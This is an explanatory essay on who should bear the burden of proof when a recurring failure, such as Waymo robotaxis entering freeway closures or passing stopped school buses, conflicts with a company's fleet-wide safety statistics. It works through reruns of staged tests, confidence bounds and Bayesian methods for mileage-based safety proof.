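# Burden of proof when one failure contradicts a statistical safety claim

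## A good safety record and a recurring fault: the Waymo freeway case

The burden of proof is the duty to supply evidence for a claim, and whoever has this duty loses if the evidence falls short. Courts assign it in every trial. For example, a prosecutor must prove guilt, and a defendant who proves nothing still goes free if the prosecutor fails. Regulators assign it too, often without using the phrase, when they decide whether a company must show that a product is safe before selling it or officials must show that it is dangerous before stopping the sale.

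The burden of proof is hard to assign for automated systems because two kinds of evidence can support different conclusions about their safety. A company may count injuries over millions of uses and find fewer than people cause when they do the same job. A critic may identify one situation in which the same system fails repeatedly. Both can be right, and somebody then has to decide who must prove what before the system may start, continue or resume operating. Any authority that licensed frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) would face that decision. Driverless cars have a longer public record, and in 2026 such a dispute arose over the freeway driving of Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet.

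### The events of 2026

Waymo carries passengers in driverless cars in 15 US cities. Its cars had driven on California highways for years before the company opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, as Paoletto reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026).

The following April, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. The main record of that spring is *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for vehicle safety. Waymo listed one such event on 11 April and five on 19 April. Its internal Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until the company could better detect and respond to closures.

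On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a lane closure into freeway lanes with active construction. A Bay Area couple said that month, in CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, that the car they were riding in had sped through a construction zone with police behind it. The committee met on 19 May and restricted freeway driving again, this time until Waymo had found and addressed the root causes.

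Waymo said the software had put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. On 1 June a second internal body, the Safety Board, asked for more information about how the cars performed around construction zones, and on 8 June it decided on a recall. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, all with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system and able to drive on freeways with nobody at the wheel. Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect.

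Waymo owns all the cars and the remedy was mostly software, so no car had to go back to a dealer. The new software recognized construction zones better, gave them higher priority relative to other hazards and slowed the car when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to catch planned closures earlier and let remote staff do more for a car that had strayed into one. It started installing the software on 16 June, filed the first version of the report with NHTSA on 17 June, began to resume freeway rides on 25 June and finished the installation by 29 June. Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reports a spring total of 13 events, none involving a collision or an injury.

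The fault came back in the autumn. Rivers reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) that the filing for a second recall records eight closed-lane incidents involving Waymo cars between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The last three evidently involved the cars that entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

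The date the three cars entered the closed lanes matters because Waymo had changed its software on 6 November. If they had entered on 5 November, they would have shown only that Waymo had not yet corrected the fault. Wilkins, in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026), quotes the same federal filing, which puts the update to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes" a few days before three vehicles drove in lanes that cones had marked as closed. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on Tuesday 17 November, also places the US 101 incursion in the previous week, which is consistent with Monday the 9th but not with the 5th.

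Waymo completed a separate update on 6 November, but it concerned police hand signals, not closed lanes. The update to reduce exposure seems intended more to keep cars away from closures than to help them recognize cones. The 9 November entries show that cars could still reach some closures and drive into them. The June software was supposed to improve recognition, and all eleven autumn incidents count as evidence against that improvement.

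According to Rivers, another Waymo car encountered a traffic break on Highway 280 in San Francisco a day after the US 101 incursion. In a traffic break, highway patrol cars hold back the vehicles behind them to clear the road ahead. The Waymo briefly moved onto the shoulder and appeared to try to get past.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which regulates driverless cars in the state, barred Waymo from operating or testing its autonomous vehicles on California freeways from 11 November. Its spokesman, Jonathan Groveman, told KQED that driverless freeway driving posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered zones with workers and equipment. He added that the new incidents had occurred despite restrictions and corrective measures introduced after the incidents of 18 May. Waymo then suspended its freeway rides in the rest of the country.

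On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole fleet. The closed-lane recall covers both the fifth and sixth generations of the driving system. Waymo had not finished a remedy for it by the end of the month and is keeping the cars off freeways for now. The other recall dealt with hand signals at intersections.

### Total harm and behaviour in one kind of place

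Waymo answers events like these with a fleet statistic, a rate of harm across all its vehicles. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the company maintains that its cars do better than comparable human drivers and have far fewer crashes that injure someone. Rivers repeats a company figure of 95% fewer serious crashes. A Waymo spokesperson stressed that the US 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions.

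The DMV did not contest any of this in the reasons that Groveman gave. Waymo reported the incursions to the federal government itself and did not deny them. The two sides agree on the facts to an unusual degree for a regulatory fight. They disagree because the figures and the restriction are about different things.

Even if the comparison behind it holds up, the 95% figure is about total harm. It compares serious crashes of every kind, wherever the cars drive, with those human drivers would have caused over the same distance. The DMV's finding concerns only how the cars behave in freeway closures where people are working, and what may happen there next. It is based on a recurring failure, meaning the same kind of failure happening repeatedly in ordinary use, without a controlled test.

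Neither claim rules out much about the other. Suppose human drivers would have had 1,000 serious crashes over some distance and Waymo's cars had 50. Now add ten crashes in which a Waymo car badly injures a road worker. The total rises to 60 and the reduction falls only from 95% to 94%, yet those ten injuries would end the programme in most cities. Conversely, a fleet could handle every row of cones perfectly and still injure more people than human drivers do, through ordinary mistakes at junctions.

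Freeway closures also make up very little of what the average measures. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, so most of the miles behind the company's figure were probably driven on city streets, and only a small share of the freeway miles can have passed a closed lane. One way to connect the two claims would be to compare how often Waymo's cars and human drivers enter a closure when they encounter one. Human drivers go through cones too. If Waymo could show that its cars do so less often, it would address the DMV's concern directly, which the 95% figure does not do.

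Between April and November, Waymo reported 24 closed-lane events (13 in spring, 11 in autumn) without a collision or an injury. This is evidence in Waymo's favour. A car that misreads cones may still detect a person or a parked truck and stop, and if it does so reliably, entering a closed lane is less dangerous than it looks on video. But 24 is a small number, and the events came in clusters: five in Phoenix on one day, seven in the Bay Area on another, and three on US 101. When cars with the same software make the same mistake on the same day, seven events are closer to one trial than to seven. Entering a closed lane is also an error even when nobody is hurt, and Waymo itself wrote in the June report that driving at speed in a construction zone "increases the potential for collisions".

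The statement also covers only the closed-lane events. According to Claims Journal, the hand-signal recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car was obeying an officer's directions when something briefly blocked the officer from view. Federal investigators are also looking into a Waymo car that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January.

### What a burden of proof is made of

There is little disagreement about the facts, so the outcome depends on who has to prove what and how strong the proof must be. Lawyers divide the burden of proof into two duties, which can fall on different parties.

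The burden of production is the duty to bring enough evidence for a decision maker to consider a question. A report of three cars inside a closure near Burlingame, with a date and a place, clearly meets it, while a letter to the DMV complaining that robotaxis feel unsafe would not. Once someone meets this burden, the authority must look at the matter and the other side must usually answer, but the person who met it has not yet won.

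A party with the burden of persuasion must convince the decision maker, and loses if doubt remains. The burden decides the outcome only when the evidence is not overwhelming either way. According to KQED, California's restriction stays until Waymo "demonstrates to the Department" that it has taken effective corrective action, so the company now has this burden.

Suppose Waymo returns in the spring with new software, simulation results and a clean record from supervised drives, but the DMV's engineers still cannot tell how the cars would handle a closure with an unfamiliar layout. Under the present terms, the cars would stay off the freeway. If the DMV had instead imposed a 60-day suspension that lapsed unless officials proved a continuing hazard, the cars would return to US 101 on the same evidence.

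The standard of proof is how convincing the evidence must be. In most civil cases, a court asks whether a claim is more likely true than not. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, and US courts have an intermediate standard, "clear and convincing evidence", for certain matters such as some fraud claims. A safety regulator could set its standard in engineering terms, such as the number of closures the cars must pass without entering one. The word "effective" doesn't specify a standard. Fifty uneventful closures might satisfy an official who wants to know whether the new software probably beats the old, but one who wants near-certainty that cars enter fewer than one closure in a thousand would need to see thousands.

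The standard of proof is separate from the scope of the claim, though the two are easy to confuse. Groveman's condition is about correcting a fault. Paoletto describes a broader one, in which Waymo has to show that its cars can cope with roadworks, emergency scenes and complicated road conditions in general before they return to freeways. A company could completely fix how its cars handle cones and still not meet that condition. Waymo may therefore find it harder to prove a broad claim to a lenient standard than a narrow claim to a strict one.

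A presumption is a conclusion that a decision maker accepts from limited evidence until the other side rebuts it. The June return to freeways depended on something like a presumption that Waymo's new software had fixed the fault, which held until October. The same thing happened with school buses. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo described cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off again while its red lights were flashing. All the affected cars had the new software by then. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into nearly 3,000 vehicles to find out whether the fix had failed, because, as Claims Journal reports, most of the violations took place after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

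Since 11 November, the presumption on California freeways has been against Waymo. The DMV concluded from a limited number of incursions on a few roads that the company's driverless driving is hazardous on every freeway in the state. Such a broad conclusion from a small sample would be indefensible for human drivers. Eleven taxi drivers ignoring cones would not justify banning all taxi drivers from freeways. The conclusion is easier to defend for Waymo because its cars run common software and the company itself estimated in June that every affected vehicle had the defect. In US federal civil courts, a presumption normally requires the opposing party only to produce evidence and does not shift the burden of persuasion. California's terms are stricter because they place both burdens on Waymo.

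### First permission, failure and reinstatement

The burden of proof need not stay with one party for the life of a system. An authority assigns it, openly or by default, when first permitting the system, when responding to a failure, and when deciding whether a suspended system may resume.

When a company first applies for permission, it usually has both the burden of production and the burden of persuasion, because no driverless record exists yet, the applicant knows its design better than anyone, and the applicant is the one seeking a change. California requires a permit before a company may run cars without drivers on its roads, so an application that leaves officials in doubt should fail. Waymo describes its expansion as a series of steps, from closed-course trials to phased testing on public roads, and its years of freeway driving before the first paying passenger fit that pattern.

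When a failure occurs, the system is already in use under a permission the company earned, so whoever wants to stop it generally has to produce evidence first. In November, the DMV cited the closure on US 101, the traffic break and the events of May. It had no injury to cite and did not wait for one. In the federal recalls, Waymo itself decided that it had a safety defect to report, under a different legal test from the DMV's.

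Waymo has nearly all the evidence, including recordings from every car and the number of closures its cars passed correctly, while outsiders see a video or an officer's account. If critics or officials had to prove their case from that alone, a company could improve its position by disclosing less. This is a good reason to make the company produce its data once a failure has come to light, even where the authority keeps the burden of persuasion.

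Waymo went through reinstatement in June and faced it again in November under different terms, which makes this the most instructive stage of the case. Waymo's own committee and board made every June decision in the chronology it filed with NHTSA. The committee had required that the root causes be found and addressed before the cars returned. The cars began to return nine days after the first software installation, while some vehicles were still waiting for the update. Waymo was losing freeway fares, and it resolved any remaining doubt itself. In November the DMV took that decision away from Waymo within California. After seeing one remedy fail, the DMV no longer accepted the installation of new software as proof that the fault was gone.

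One objection is that this condition penalizes experience, since a newcomer with no freeway record might, on paper, get permission more easily than a company with years of driving behind it. The objection has some force against the broad version of the condition, which covers emergency scenes and complex road conditions and would make Waymo argue its whole freeway case again. It has much less force against the narrow version, because a known failure is information that no newcomer's file contains, and having to address that failure is a smaller burden than having to prove everything again.

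A more serious objection is that the restriction sends people who would have taken a Waymo on the freeway to human drivers or city streets. If the 95% figure held on freeways, which is a large assumption, each month of delay would mean some serious crashes that the cars would have avoided. But this argument would not lift the restriction under California's terms, which, as KQED reports them, require Waymo to demonstrate that it has corrected a fault. More miles and a better percentage, however sound, would not demonstrate that. Whether a regulator should set such terms is a fair question.

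Waymo also needs a way to gather the evidence. KQED reports that the restriction covers testing as well as operation, while Paoletto reports that the company plans to keep testing on highways with a "trained autonomous specialist" in the car. Both accounts can be true if the restriction on testing applies only to cars with nobody aboard, and Groveman did speak of driverless operations. If so, Waymo can show the DMV how its software approaches a closure, with a person ready to take over. If the restriction covered every kind of test, Waymo would have to make its case from simulation, private tracks and other states' freeways. It would then have no good way to meet the burden of proof, which would make that burden hard to distinguish from a ban.

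Outside California the terms are looser. Waymo suspended freeway rides there on its own initiative, to "evaluate our performance", and apart from the open federal recall, it can resume them when its own committees are satisfied. In Phoenix the company is therefore the one that has to be convinced, even though a car there may run the same software and have the same history with cones as a car in San Francisco.

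## What one reproducible failure proves

A failure is reproducible if it happens again when someone deliberately recreates the conditions. The closed-lane incidents of 2026 were recurring rather than reproducible failures, since nobody arranged them. A failure that testers can repeat on demand is stronger evidence, but how much it proves depends on the claim a critic uses it against.

An absolute claim is that a system never does a certain thing, such as drive past a stopped school bus. One filmed counterexample refutes it, however well the car drives elsewhere. A reliability claim is that the system handles a certain situation well nearly every time. A single failure is weak evidence against it, since reliable drivers also make mistakes, so testing it takes repeated trials. A comparative claim is that the system causes less harm per mile than people do. It rests on a fleet statistic, which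 may barely change even if a car fails every time in one rare situation.

People on both sides treat evidence about one claim as if it settled another. A critic whose single video refutes an absolute claim may talk as if it also refuted the comparative claim. A company makes the reverse mistake when it answers a question about school buses with its overall crash rate.

### What reruns can show

Suppose a car fails in a staged scene, then fails again in all five reruns. If the runs are independent, meaning that one result doesn't affect another, and the car fails each run with probability p, the probability of five failures in a row is p⁵. A car that failed half the time would have about a 3% chance of failing all five. Statisticians conventionally rule out any value of p that would give the observed result less than a 5% chance. Solving p⁵ = 0.05 gives a p of about 0.55, so the testers can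 say with 95% confidence that the car fails in that situation more than about 55% of the time. With ten failures in ten reruns, the figure would be about 74%.

Five runs are enough to refute a reliability claim, because nobody would call a car reliable if it failed half the time. Proving reliability takes many more runs. At 95% confidence, five clean runs show only that the failure probability is below about 45%, and a company would need 59 clean runs to show that it is below 5%.

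Successes count as much as failures. Five failures in 20 runs show only that the failure probability is above about 10%. If a critic leaves out the 15 successes, the result looks like five failures in five runs, which would put the probability above about 55%.

The weak point in the calculation is its assumption that the runs are independent. Runs on the same street, in the same light and with the same car are nearly identical, and software tends to behave similarly when given similar input. Ten failures may therefore show that the car nearly always fails in that exact scene, but little about how it handles school buses in general. Testers can check whether the problem is broader by changing the light, the speed or the model of bus and seeing whether the failure still occurs.

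### Why the average barely moves

In an invented example, a fleet drives 200 million miles a year and has 36 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had 200 over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. The cars also enter closed lanes 40 times a year, and one entry in 100 injures a road worker. The 36 crashes include none of these injuries, so counting them adds 0.4 a year, or two every five years. The total rises to 36.4 and the reduction falls to 81.8%. Nobody could detect that change in real data.

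The workers' own risk may have changed a great deal. If human drivers would have entered eight of the same closures, with the same chance of hurting someone each time, they would have injured 0.08 workers a year, a fifth as many as the fleet does. If they would have entered 80, the fleet has halved the workers' risk. The overall reduction is 81.8% in both cases, so it can't be used to tell whether the workers are better or worse off.

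Exposure is how often a system meets the conditions in which it could fail, and it can grow tenfold in more than one way. If the company sent the same number of cars onto roads with far more roadworks, they would enter 400 closed lanes and injure four workers a year. The reduction would fall to 80%, which still looks excellent. If the whole fleet grew tenfold instead, it would also injure four workers a year, but its ordinary crashes and the human benchmark would grow tenfold too, so the reduction would not change.

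| Case | Miles a year | Closed lanes entered | Workers injured | All injury crashes | Crashes with human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No closed lanes entered | 200 million | 0 | 0 | 36 | 200 | 82% |
| Closed lanes included | 200 million | 40 | 0.4 | 36.4 | 200 | 81.8% |
| Ten times the roadworks | 200 million | 400 | 4 | 40 | 200 | 80% |
| Ten times the fleet | 2 billion | 400 | 4 | 364 | 2,000 | 81.8% |

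Exposure adds up across a fleet because the cars share software. If one robotaxi passes a stopped school bus because of its software, every car running that version will tend to do the same in the same conditions.

Waymo's school-bus recall is a good example. Cars that had stopped for a school bus would calculate that they might be in its way and drive on. Waymo had designed them to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. It told NHTSA that this design had not caused the fault until a software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Waymo estimated that all 3,067 cars covered by the recall had the fault.

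Because the cars share software, testers can also learn something about thousands of them from five runs with one. But Phil Koopman points out in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* that any software update can undermine predictions based on past crash data. An update can also make a critic's old video obsolete.

### The Dawn Project's staged tests

The Dawn Project, a US campaign group, has staged tests of this kind with Tesla cars since 2022. On 12 June 2025 it ran one on a quiet street in Austin, Texas, ten days before Tesla launched its robotaxi service there. Streetsblog USA's *Are Tesla’s First Robotaxis Safe For U.S. Roads?* (2025) describes the set-up. Volunteers placed a Tesla Model Y in one lane, with a school bus several hundred yards away in the opposite lane. As the car sped up to 25 mph, the bus driver switched on the flashing red lights and extended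 the stop arm, and a volunteer placed a child-sized mannequin in the car's path. The car drove past the bus and hit the mannequin. The group repeated the run seven times and got the same result each time.

The Dawn Project (2025) identified the software as version 13.2.9 of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driver-assistance system. Eight failures in eight runs imply a failure probability above 69% in that scene. NewsNation's *Safety concerns emerge as Tesla robotaxis prepare for launch* reports six failures in six runs, which would imply a probability above 61%. Either figure is incompatible with a claim that this version reliably stops for a school bus in such a scene without driver intervention.

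Tesla did not answer NewsNation's request for comment. It had objected to an earlier test, in 2022, in which a Tesla drove at 40 mph between cones towards a small mannequin on a California racetrack. Tesla's lawyers sent a cease-and-desist letter, according to Fortune (2022). The letter relied on a website's claim that the driver had never engaged Full Self-Driving, because the system needs map data and the test took place on a closed course. The Dawn Project replied with a sworn statement that the system was on. WhichCar, an Australian motoring site, asked the group how many tests it had completed.

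The Dawn Project also ran fifteen tests on a public road in Goleta, California, at speeds from 15 to 55 mph. Testers pulled the mannequins across the road, and on every run the driver showed the camera that the system was engaged. Footage of the display is much stronger evidence against Tesla's objection than a sworn statement is.

The human driver is a harder problem for the critics. Carscoops notes that Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is meant for a "fully attentive driver", who in normal use should brake for the bus. The Austin test therefore shows what the software does alone, but doesn't estimate how often a supervised Tesla hits a child. The result would apply more directly if Tesla removed the driver and kept the same software, but Elon Musk, its chief executive, said the robotaxis would run different software. If so, someone would have to repeat the test with a robotaxi before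 using the result against the robotaxi service. Arthur Maltin, the Dawn Project's coordinator, told NewsNation that a repair limited to robotaxis would leave the fault in hundreds of thousands of other Teslas.

The test scene was based on a real crash, though critics also object that staged scenes are unrepresentative. According to Autobody News' *Group Calls for Tesla Full Self-Driving Software Ban After Failed Safety Tests*, the group wanted to recreate a North Carolina crash in which a Tesla in self-driving mode passed a stopped school bus and struck a child. In the test, the car failed to stop for a real bus with real lights, although at 25 mph it had several times the distance it needed. The use of a mannequin doesn't explain that failure. A mannequin may not look like a child to a camera, and a tester can push one out too late for any driver to stop, but the car should have stopped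 for the bus anyway. If such scenes are rare, the fault will cause less harm, but the reruns measure only what happens once the scene occurs.

Another complaint is that critics keep searching until something fails. Dan O'Dowd, who founded the Dawn Project, had run dozens of similar tests in other states before the one in Austin. Searching this way can exaggerate a failure rate. If a car fails 30% of the time in each of 1,000 different scenes, a critic who tries every scene five times has about a 91% chance of finding at least one with five failures in five, and might then announce a failure rate above 55% there. The critic can correct for this by discarding those five runs and testing the scene again. If its true failure rate is 30%, five new runs would all fail only about once in 400 attempts.

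Deliberately searching for failures is legitimate if they are then counted on fresh trials. A large fleet will also come across the scenes that cause failures just by driving, and real people will be in them.

O'Dowd also has a commercial interest, because he runs a company that offers competing software (CleanTechnica, 2025). That is a reason to check his results, and a reproducible failure is unusually easy to check. Tesla or NHTSA could hire a school bus and repeat the test in an afternoon.

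His demands go further than his evidence. In August 2022 he called on NHTSA to ban Full Self-Driving until Musk "proves it won't mow down children". Taken literally, this would give Tesla the burden of persuasion on an absolute claim, which no number of clean runs could establish. The tests support a narrower demand, that Tesla show that its current software stops for a school bus in a stated number of runs.

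### Waymo's school buses before and after the recall

In June 2025 O'Dowd told Streetsblog USA that Waymo had not had this sort of trouble with school buses. Two months later Waymo released the software that caused its cars to drive on.

NHTSA opened the first federal investigation in October 2025 on the basis of one media report about a Waymo in Atlanta, according to the agency's opening notice, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*. One documented failure was enough to meet the burden of production, although it could not show how often the cars failed.

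The failure recurred in Austin, where cameras on the school district's buses filmed 19 violations by Waymo cars between 19 August, the first day of school, and 14 November 2025, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. In its recall filing, Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault, the earliest from 25 September. At least seven of the Austin violations were therefore not among those 12. Some may not have led to a citation, but the cars were probably passing buses for more than one reason.

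Waymo installed its fix between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall in December. On 20 November, the district complained in a letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), that five violations had occurred after the company's 5 November assurance that updates were in place. In one of them, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the streets at school travel times until it could "guarantee" that they would obey the law. Waymo refused. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company believed the update had already made its cars better than human drivers around school buses.

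The five violations show that Waymo's assurance was premature, but they are poor evidence against the fix. All of them happened before Waymo had finished installing the fix, so some or all of the cars may have been running the old software. *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026) places all 19 violations after the update, but the dates rule that out.

Later violations are better evidence. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test with two cars. Its transport director told School Transportation News, in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, that two or three more violations followed. A test of that length could easily miss the problem. Even 40 clean runs (an invented number) would have been compatible with a failure in one encounter out of 14. The district had counted 24 violations by mid-January.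 An official told The Texas Tribune (2026) that the district had issued 25 tickets by early March and that Waymo had paid them all on time. No Waymo had struck a child while passing a bus by then. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports one more violation on 25 March.

There were about seven violations in the 18 weeks after the fix, or 0.4 a week, compared with 1.5 a week before it. Holidays account for part of the drop. The software probably improved too, but not enough for Waymo to say the problem was over.

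One of the seven also had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January, a Waymo with nobody aboard stopped for a bus that was picking up children. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan a prompt asking whether the vehicle was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms.

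The fault that Waymo described in its recall may have been absent that morning, but the car still did not wait for the school bus while children were boarding. A company can therefore repair a particular piece of software and still be wrong that its cars now wait for school buses, because the service also depends on remote staff, and a test of the cars alone would not cover their mistakes.

Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus at that stop had human drivers. Waymo's 25 tickets are a tiny share of the little over 7,000 illegal passes the district records each year, but Waymo's cars are also a tiny share of Austin's traffic. A fair comparison would require knowing how many stopped buses each group met. The district's transport director attributed a fall from at least 10,000 passes a year partly to fewer repeat offenders after the cameras arrived. This suggests that a ticket may persuade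 a human driver to stop next time, while a robotaxi fleet will keep making the same mistake until the company changes something.

The national evidence is less clear. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents behind NHTSA's November 2026 inquiry came after the fix. In Austin most came before it, so NHTSA must be counting many incidents that the district's tickets do not cover. The fix may still have worked, because the period after it was about four times as long as the period before. If there were 30 incidents in the three months before and 40 in the year after, most would have come after the fix even though the monthly rate fell by two-thirds. NHTSA has kept the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), so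 outsiders cannot do this calculation with the real numbers.

Waymo says it has received no citations since March. In Austin, where cameras cover every bus, several school months without a citation would be good evidence of further improvement. The same record would be weaker evidence in cities with fewer cameras, where a car can pass a bus unrecorded.

A reproducible failure makes a claimed fix much easier to test, because someone can run the same scene with the new software instead of waiting for the next incident. If the old version failed all eight runs and the new one passes all eight, something has almost certainly improved. But eight clean runs show only that the new failure probability is below about 31%, at 95% confidence, so a regulator concerned about children at bus stops should ask for many more.

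### What a critic should disclose

A critic should give the exact software version, because a failure in one version may not occur in the next. For a driverless service, the critic should also report whether a remote assistant took part.

A report of the failure needs to describe the conditions in enough detail for a stranger to recreate them. For a school-bus test, they include the car's speed, the light and weather, how far the car was from the bus when the stop arm came out, the size and movement of the mannequin, and anything the person in the driver's seat touched. These details also let the company raise specific objections, such as that the mannequin appeared too late for any car to stop.

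The number of attempts matters most, and it has to include the successes and any runs the testers threw out. "The car hit the mannequin five times" could mean five hits in five runs or five hits in 200. The critic should also say how many other scenes the group tried first and whether the published count began only after the group had chosen this scene.

A critic who presents these facts has met the burden of production on a reliability claim, and the authority has good reason to ask the company for a reply. The company should have to disclose the same facts about its own tests. For example, if Waymo wanted to rely on the four hours in the Austin parking lot, it would need to publish how many times its cars approached a bus, which software they used, and how often they remained stopped until the stop arm folded in.

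## What fleet statistics can and cannot show

The reasoning behind reruns of a staged test also applies to driving on public roads. Miles replace runs, and crashes, injuries or deaths replace failures. But deaths are so rare per mile that even a very long distance without one proves little about how often a fleet's cars kill people.

### The bound from a clean record

Statisticians usually model rare events such as fatal crashes as a Poisson process, in which events happen independently and at a constant average rate. If a fleet averages λ events per mile, the probability that it drives n miles without any is e^(−λn).

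The 95% upper confidence bound is the highest rate λ that the data do not rule out at the 5% cut-off used for the reruns. With no events, solving e^(−λn) = 0.05 gives λn = 3.00, so the bound is about 3/n. With one event, the bound is the rate at which the probability of at most one event, e^(−λn)(1 + λn), falls to 5%. This happens when λn is about 4.74, so the bound is about 4.74/n. The same method gives 6.30/n for two events and 7.75/n for three.

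In 2013, 1.09 people died on US roads for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a self-driving fleet has to drive 275 million miles without a death, or about 435 million with one. Even a fleet whose true death rate was half the human one would have only a 22% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death.

Testing a fleet's rate of ordinary crashes takes far less driving. *Approach for a reliability proof of autonomous vehicles compared to human drivers* (Jäger, Krolo and Jäger, 2025) estimates that ride-hail drivers in San Francisco cause a crash about every 30,800 miles. A driverless fleet could show that it matches that rate by driving about 92,000 miles without a crash. By February 2024, Waymo's driverless cars had covered 1.24 million miles in the city, and the researchers blamed the Waymo car for five of the 21 recorded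 crashes. Five crashes over that distance imply, at 95% confidence, a rate of no more than one at-fault crash per 118,000 miles.

The result was much closer for crashes that could have injured someone. Human drivers caused one about every 170,000 miles. Jäger and colleagues put at most two of Waymo's five crashes in this group, which implies no more than one per 197,000 miles. A third crash in the group would have raised that limit to one per 160,000 miles, and the proof would have failed. The researchers had to classify the crashes using reports that often omitted the speed.

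### The calculation of 2016

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study for the US research organization RAND, is the best-known statement of the problem. Google's self-driving fleet, which later became Waymo, then had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles, assuming that nobody died.

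Kalra and Paddock also asked how far a fleet must drive to measure its death rate precisely. The relative uncertainty in a count shrinks as the count grows, so estimating the rate to within 20% takes (1.96/0.2)², or about 96, deaths. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the imaginary fleet. If the cars were actually 20% safer than human drivers, the fleet would have to drive about 5 billion miles for an even chance of proving it and 11 billion for an 80% chance.

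A regulator usually needs to know whether a death rate is below some limit, and rarely needs to know the rate to within 20%, so the 8.8 billion miles are not a minimum for every safety claim. Injury rates also take much less driving to measure. Kalra and Paddock estimated that it takes 125 million miles to measure a human-like injury rate to within 20%. Showing a 20% improvement with an 80% chance of success takes 161 million miles by their estimate, and Waymo has now driven more than that.

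In a mailing-list discussion in December 2025, the software researcher Derek Jones called the 400-year figure "just silly", because 100,000 cars each driven an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking what a company could prove before anyone allowed mass operation. Jones's 100,000 cars would already be on the road. Strigini compared this to aviation, where an official can learn from accident statistics that most airliners have been safe, but not whether a new type will be one of the exceptions.

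So a company that must prove a low death rate before it starts can't do it by test driving alone. If an authority lets the fleet grow first, the fleet will drive the miles needed, but passengers and other road users will bear the risk in the meantime.

### Confidence before the first mile

The 95% in these calculations means that a fleet less safe than human drivers would have had at most a 5% chance of such a good record. It does not mean that the fleet has a 95% chance of being as safe as human drivers. To calculate that probability, an assessor also needs a starting probability, which Bayes' theorem then updates as the fleet drives more miles.

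Strigini considers this more realistic than judging a car by its mileage alone, since nobody would develop a driverless car without precautions that justify some confidence in advance. But an ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible death rate. No engineer can justify all these probabilities, and with few or no deaths, the answer depends heavily on them.

Conservative Bayesian inference requires less input from the assessor. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), the assessor states a target death rate and their confidence that the car already meets it. Many sets of starting probabilities fit that statement. The method uses the set that gives the least confidence once the driving data are included, so an unnoticed optimistic assumption can't inflate the result.

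Zhao and colleagues use a goal of one hundredth of the human death rate. If an assessor is 90% confident that a car meets this goal, the worst case after a clean record is that the remaining 10% is the probability that the car is only just more dangerous than a human driver, because such a car is the hardest to detect. The starting odds are 9 to 1 in favour of the safe car, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1. Driving n miles without a death multiplies the odds by about e^(1.08 × 10⁻⁸ × n), which reaches the required factor of 2.1 after 69 million miles. An assessor who starts with only 10% confidence has odds of 1 to 9 and needs a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles.

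The standard calculation requires 275 million miles, which falls between the two. A record of 100 million miles without a death would satisfy the first assessor but come nowhere near convincing the second, and neither would be wrong. Most of the argument is then about the starting confidence. If the company has the burden of persuasion, it has to justify starting at 90% with evidence such as simulations or a simple backup system that engineers have verified separately.

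One death greatly increases the mileage the method requires. To support a limit of 0.412 deaths per 100 million miles after one death, the confident assessor needs 3.88 billion miles, while an assessor who initially treats all death rates as equally likely needs 1.15 billion. For the human rate, the same formula raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The increase is so large because, in the worst case, the assessor's confidence depended on the car having a death rate as low as one in 10¹⁵ miles, and a single death is strong evidence against that.

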